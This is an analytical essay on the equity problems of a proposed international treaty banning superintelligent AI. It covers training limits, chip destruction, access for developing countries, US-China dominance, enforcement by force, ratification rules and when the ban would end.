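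Supporters of a ban can reply that the leaders would not keep the thing the treaty forbids. A country that has tested a bomb has a working bomb, but a company with a powerful chatbot does not have ASI. Latecomers could also catch up without breaking the ban, which was impossible under the test-ban treaty. If negotiators set the training limit at the level of the largest existing models instead of below it, India could lawfully train a model as large as any American one, and the remaining lead would come from skill, data and money.

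A universal limit at today's highest level would be more equal but less safe, because it would let many more developers work close to the danger. It might also make the United States less willing to sign. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks with China. American membership may depend on freezing that lead in place, as it did with the test ban.

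### Deleting models and destroying chips

An AI treaty could deal with unequal starting points as the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) did, by requiring owners to destroy what they have. The main difficulty would be hidden copies of models.

Deletion might also hurt the countries it was meant to help. Applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already run on Chinese models with published parameters, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. A duty to delete every large model would take useful tools away from hospitals and businesses in countries that have never trained one. The engineers who built the models would still know how to rebuild them when the ban ended.

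A prohibition could instead require owners to share their existing models with every party. That would reduce the leaders' advantage without destroying anything useful, but it would also give more people access to the models' dangerous abilities. Bessent says attackers are already using Chinese models in cyberattacks. Sharing would be easier to defend for older models that are close in ability to those anyone can download.

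Chips are easier to destroy because inspectors can count them and watch a machine crush them. But every country has ordinary uses for chips, so a treaty could not eliminate them all, as was done with chemical weapons. The parties would have to agree on a ceiling. Suppose one country has a million Nvidia H100 chips, another has 10,000, and the treaty allows each country 10,000. The first country would have to destroy 990,000 chips, worth about 31 billion dollars at 2025 prices, and the second would have to destroy none.

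Even an equal ceiling on each country's chips might not look equal, because India and Kenya would be allowed the same number. A ceiling per person would allow India, with 1.45 billion people, more than four times as many chips as the United States. Neither ceiling alone would prevent prohibited training. On the 2025 draft's assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations, the amount the draft prohibits, in little more than a day. Inspectors would still have to monitor the remaining chips, so destroying the others would make countries more equal without making violations much harder.

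Locking the chips would waste less. Finke describes proposals in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop development by withholding its key. If Washington and Beijing alone held keys, there would be two classes of member. If every party held one, a single government could block everyone's work over an unrelated dispute. Having the parties vote on when to use the keys would reduce both problems but slow the response in an emergency.

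### Access to permitted AI

Civilians lost almost nothing when armies gave up poison gas. Limits on AI training would affect them much more, because the same general-purpose model may be useful in a hospital and dangerous elsewhere. Finke assumes that governments expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial, lasting increase in economic growth, which they would have to forgo while the limits were in force.

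A universal prohibition could hurt latecomers more than leaders. American companies would keep earning money from the models they had already trained, while poorer countries would lose growth they need more. Ajay Kumar, a former Indian defence secretary, notes in *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) that development and productivity are India's more immediate concerns in AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president, warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", The Daily Jagran reports. Xi may have other motives, since China wants developing countries to use its models, but his warning may still be right.

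A ban on ASI need not cover useful AI, however. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, proposes a narrower approach in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). He wants governments to halt the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself, while people continue to build controllable tools for science and medicine. Finke also considers limiting what a model can do, such as copying itself without human help, instead of limiting computing. Such a rule would leave latecomers much freer, but it would be harder to apply because nobody has a definition of dangerous capabilities that developers couldn't get around.

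The Indian Express advises India to join any open framework but to make oversight conditional on "equitable access to compute and models". The NPT contains a similar promise about nuclear energy and the CWC about chemical trade, and many developing countries think the supplier countries have not kept these promises. An AI treaty could avoid some of these disputes by stating how much computing power each party may use, who must provide it and at what price.

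Renting computing over the internet would give latecomers only weak access, because the supplier can end it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres. Those limits are aimed at a rival, but a country with no chips of its own could reasonably worry that it would be next. Such a country would be safer with some monitored chips on its own territory and more than one foreign supplier. Xi has proposed a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, which could become one alternative to American companies.

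### Who would make the rules

Some Indian commentators object to letting the United States and China decide for everyone. Kumar writes that the rest of the world cannot risk being "merely a decision-taker". The Tribune warns that strategic stability talks between the two countries could become an effort to set rules for all the others. It calls for India to help define an AI "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the meanings themselves.

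Other governments have tried to widen the discussion. On 21 September 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, leaders of 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Aguirre counts 22 countries, perhaps because 22 leaders signed, and says that Finland and Norway led it. The signatories also included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya.

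The call asks companies to publish their safety procedures and accept mandatory testing and outside review, but it does not demand a ban on ASI. Governments would agree on common standards and report serious incidents to one another. The UN would consider creating a body, roughly like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI systems crossed agreed levels of capability. That could give smaller countries some of the say they want, but neither the United States nor China signed the call.

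India did not sign either, nor did Japan, South Korea or Britain. In The Tribune's view, India wanted to keep its options open, though the call raises the same concern India has about freezing the gap. India's complaint about exclusion would be stronger if it had joined the governments asking for wider rules. It may have hoped for better terms elsewhere, like those it got in its 2005 nuclear agreement with the United States.

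The two leading powers, the United States and China, held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House said the next meeting would take place by November.

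On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. At their meeting in Shenzhen later that month, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced the agreement afterwards, but neither government included it in a written statement.

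The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that the two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that cites people close to the negotiations, had expected the governments to discuss three subjects:

- shared categories and levels of AI risk;
- which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not;
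- a wider framework in which more countries could be heard.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the Chinese and US governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would not amount to a ban. The Straits Times quotes Chan as saying that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

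Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His administration prefers a voluntary accord with six American companies. On 3 December it agreed with the companies on dates for appointing outside auditors and setting up internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

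The United States and China have so far agreed on nothing that imposes rules on other countries, so the charge of a duopoly is mainly a warning about the future. A ban also seems unlikely to work without the two countries. The Indian Express argues from years of UN talks about cyberattacks that governments agree on rules only when the main adversaries take part. It warns that a system without China would become a "Western club" and encourage a rival Chinese one.

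The two leading powers could negotiate first without controlling the treaty forever. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website would allow this, since it gives nobody a veto. But The Tribune also hopes that rivalry between the two powers will limit their collusion and give India leverage. If the NPT worked partly because Washington and Moscow colluded, as Coe and Vaynman argue, that rivalry could make an AI ban harder to enforce.

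### Force against states outside the treaty

Supporters of an AI ban want to stop every country from building ASI, including those that never join the treaty and so have no duty under it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that members may need to use military force against a government that goes ahead with building it, even at the risk of war.

The website cites the limited American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran was a party to the NPT, so the strike is a poor precedent for attacking a country that had refused to join a treaty. The strike also didn't settle the conflict. In November 2026 Trump was still talking about ending "the Iran war", VOA reported.

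The best reply to the objection about consent is that a government building ASI would not ask other countries for their consent either. If the project could kill everyone, those countries would have as much right to protect their people as the builder had to run its own affairs. Sovereign equality does not give one state the right to endanger all the others. Supporters also expect few governments to refuse consent once they understand the danger.

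This reply is persuasive only if the danger is real and the accusation is correct. Few governments have the intelligence services to find a secret data centre, so most would have to trust what a powerful state told them. That state might also want to damage a rival's economy. The treaty could require an independent body to examine the evidence and hear the accused government before anyone used force. This would take time, and if the treaty made an exception for emergencies, states could easily use it to avoid the procedure.

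Trade penalties would be easier to justify. Aguirre wants countries to close their markets to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements, and members could also refuse to sell chips to states outside the treaty. These measures would not intrude on the target's territory, though they would hurt a small importer much more than China.

Even a fair procedure would protect strong states better than weak ones. The United States, Russia or China could veto any Security Council decision to authorise force against itself, and hardly any state would attack a country that could respond with nuclear weapons. A ban worded the same for every state could therefore threaten force only against those too weak to retaliate. No voting rule or definition of ASI would remove this inequality.

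### Which states would have to ratify

An AI treaty could take effect after ratification by a fixed number of states, by the United States and China, or by every state on a longer list.

| Condition | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed number of states | No country can block it | It starts without the states that could build ASI |
| The United States and China | The two leaders are bound from the first day | They write the terms, and either can stop it |
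| Every state with frontier developers or an important place in the chip supply chain | Production has few gaps | One reluctant state holds up everyone, as under the test ban |

If any twenty ratifications could bring a ban into force, the countries behind the September call could do it by themselves. The ban would bind Germany, Canada and Kenya but not the United States or China. Its members might stigmatise ASI and refuse to trade with companies that tried to build it, but in the meantime they would have given up their own projects without restraining the countries in the lead.

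A ban that left either the United States or China free to build ASI would hardly be worth having, so naming only those two would accept a power they already have. But a treaty that started with just the two of them would create the duopoly that Indian commentators fear. Other governments might have to accept terms they had not negotiated or lose access to chips. If the United States or China later left, the other would probably leave too.

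A longer list might include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential chip-making machines, materials or memory chips. Including Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, would be a problem because China claims it as its territory and would object to letting it ratify as a state. A list would also go out of date, because a country could build its first frontier laboratory soon after negotiators had fixed the names. That country could not block the treaty from taking effect, though it might be the most important one to bind.

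The NPT offers a compromise because it took effect once certain named states and a set number of others had ratified it. An AI treaty could require ratification by the United States, China and perhaps forty other states, including a minimum number from each region. The two leaders could not bring it into force alone, and no other single country could block it. Japan or the Netherlands could still join later, and members could offer such chip-supplying countries better trade terms for joining. Taiwan could promise in a separate agreement to follow the same export rules.

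Delay would matter more for an AI prohibition than it did for chemical weapons. The CWC could not take effect until at least two years after it opened for signature, which is more than three times the present American lead over China in AI models. Companies that knew the starting date might rush to train larger models first, just as France and China finished their nuclear tests before the test ban was ready. Governments could prevent this with an immediate, verified halt to larger training runs while they waited for the ratifications needed to bring the rest of the treaty into force.

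### Who decides when the ban ends

The CWC is meant to last forever, because nobody expects to need chemical weapons again. Most proposed limits on AI would end once people knew how to develop it safely. The government that decides when this has happened could then resume work ahead of everyone else.

Finke examined how eight kinds of arms-control and environmental agreement handle their own ending, including the NPT and the Paris climate agreement. None states the conditions under which its purpose is achieved and the whole treaty should end. They mostly deal with states that want to leave early. For AI, he proposes an agreement that works as follows:

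- The limits last for five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing them.
- The conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society.
- The parties must agree to the conditions. If they cannot, they may agree to extend the limits for two years or to end them.
- A party may withdraw because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

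The organisation would advise the parties, who would make the decisions. Finke prefers this because a council of experts might be stricter or more lenient than the governments, which would see its decisions as a threat to their sovereignty.

Under his plan, much depends on what happens when countries disagree about ending the limits. Suppose that after five years the United States wants to resume development and Kenya does not. If the limits lapse unless everyone agrees to extend them, as a fixed term suggests, the United States can end them by refusing. Kenya has the same right to refuse, but it has no frontier companies that could resume development. If the limits instead continue until everyone agrees to relax them, Kenya can hold back the United States, but so can a rival that only wants to stop American progress.

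Finke suggests that a smaller group of parties could decide if general agreement seemed too unlikely. This would be practical, but a group consisting of the United States and China would bring back the tiers, because those two governments would judge when the danger to everyone else had passed. He also considers ending the limits once countries create a joint AI project under international control. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing to join, much as any of the 44 states can hold up the test ban.

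Experts could help governments agree, but the choice of experts would matter. Finke suggests surveying specialists in the United States and China on the risks and the best ways to reduce them. It would take little extra effort to include specialists from countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere. These specialists might care more about unemployment or misuse, two of the risks the parties would have to weigh.

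The same withdrawal period would apply to every party but would not benefit them equally. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a party would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. But four months is useful only to a country with enough chips, engineers and electricity to restart quickly. The 2025 draft handles this better because a departing state would lose the use of its equipment.

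Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. But the treaty allowed Japan only three-fifths of the American or British battleship tonnage. Japan later demanded equal limits, failed to get them and gave notice to end the treaty. An unequal freeze can therefore last for years and still lead the disadvantaged country to leave.

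A fixed term would at least let latecomers renegotiate. The non-nuclear-weapon states lost that chance when they extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995. But developers who expected the AI limits to expire could use the five years to prepare, as Finke warns. The richest companies could prepare best, and might restart with a larger lead than before.

### Which designs answer which objections

The table matches each objection with the design most likely to help and the governments that would probably resist it.

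| Objection | Design that would help | Likely opponents | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders keep their models, chips and experts | A training limit high enough for latecomers to catch up | Governments that think that level is already unsafe | Differences in skill, data and money |
| Latecomers lose useful AI | Guaranteed computing and models from several suppliers | The countries that would have to supply them | Most profits still go to the existing owners |
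| Two countries make the rules | One vote each and no vetoes | United States and China | Influence through money and intelligence |
| Members use force against states that never joined | Trade penalties first, and an independent finding before any force | States that want to act quickly | Strong states have little to fear |
| A few states decide when the ban ends | A renewable term, with majorities required among both AI developers and other states | The leading developer | Some states can restart much faster |

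Guaranteed access and the rules on ending the ban are probably the most promising subjects for negotiation, because the leaders could accept both without giving up their current lead. They would be much less likely to give up their vetoes, although a veto that expired after ten years might be an acceptable compromise.

Latecomers would have the most bargaining power before the treaty took effect, when Washington and Beijing still needed other countries to accept inspections and restrict chip sales. India and the governments behind the September call could refuse to do either until the treaty included access to permitted AI and a vote on when the limits end. If they accepted a promise to negotiate these points later, they would have little left to bargain with once inspectors were in their data centres.
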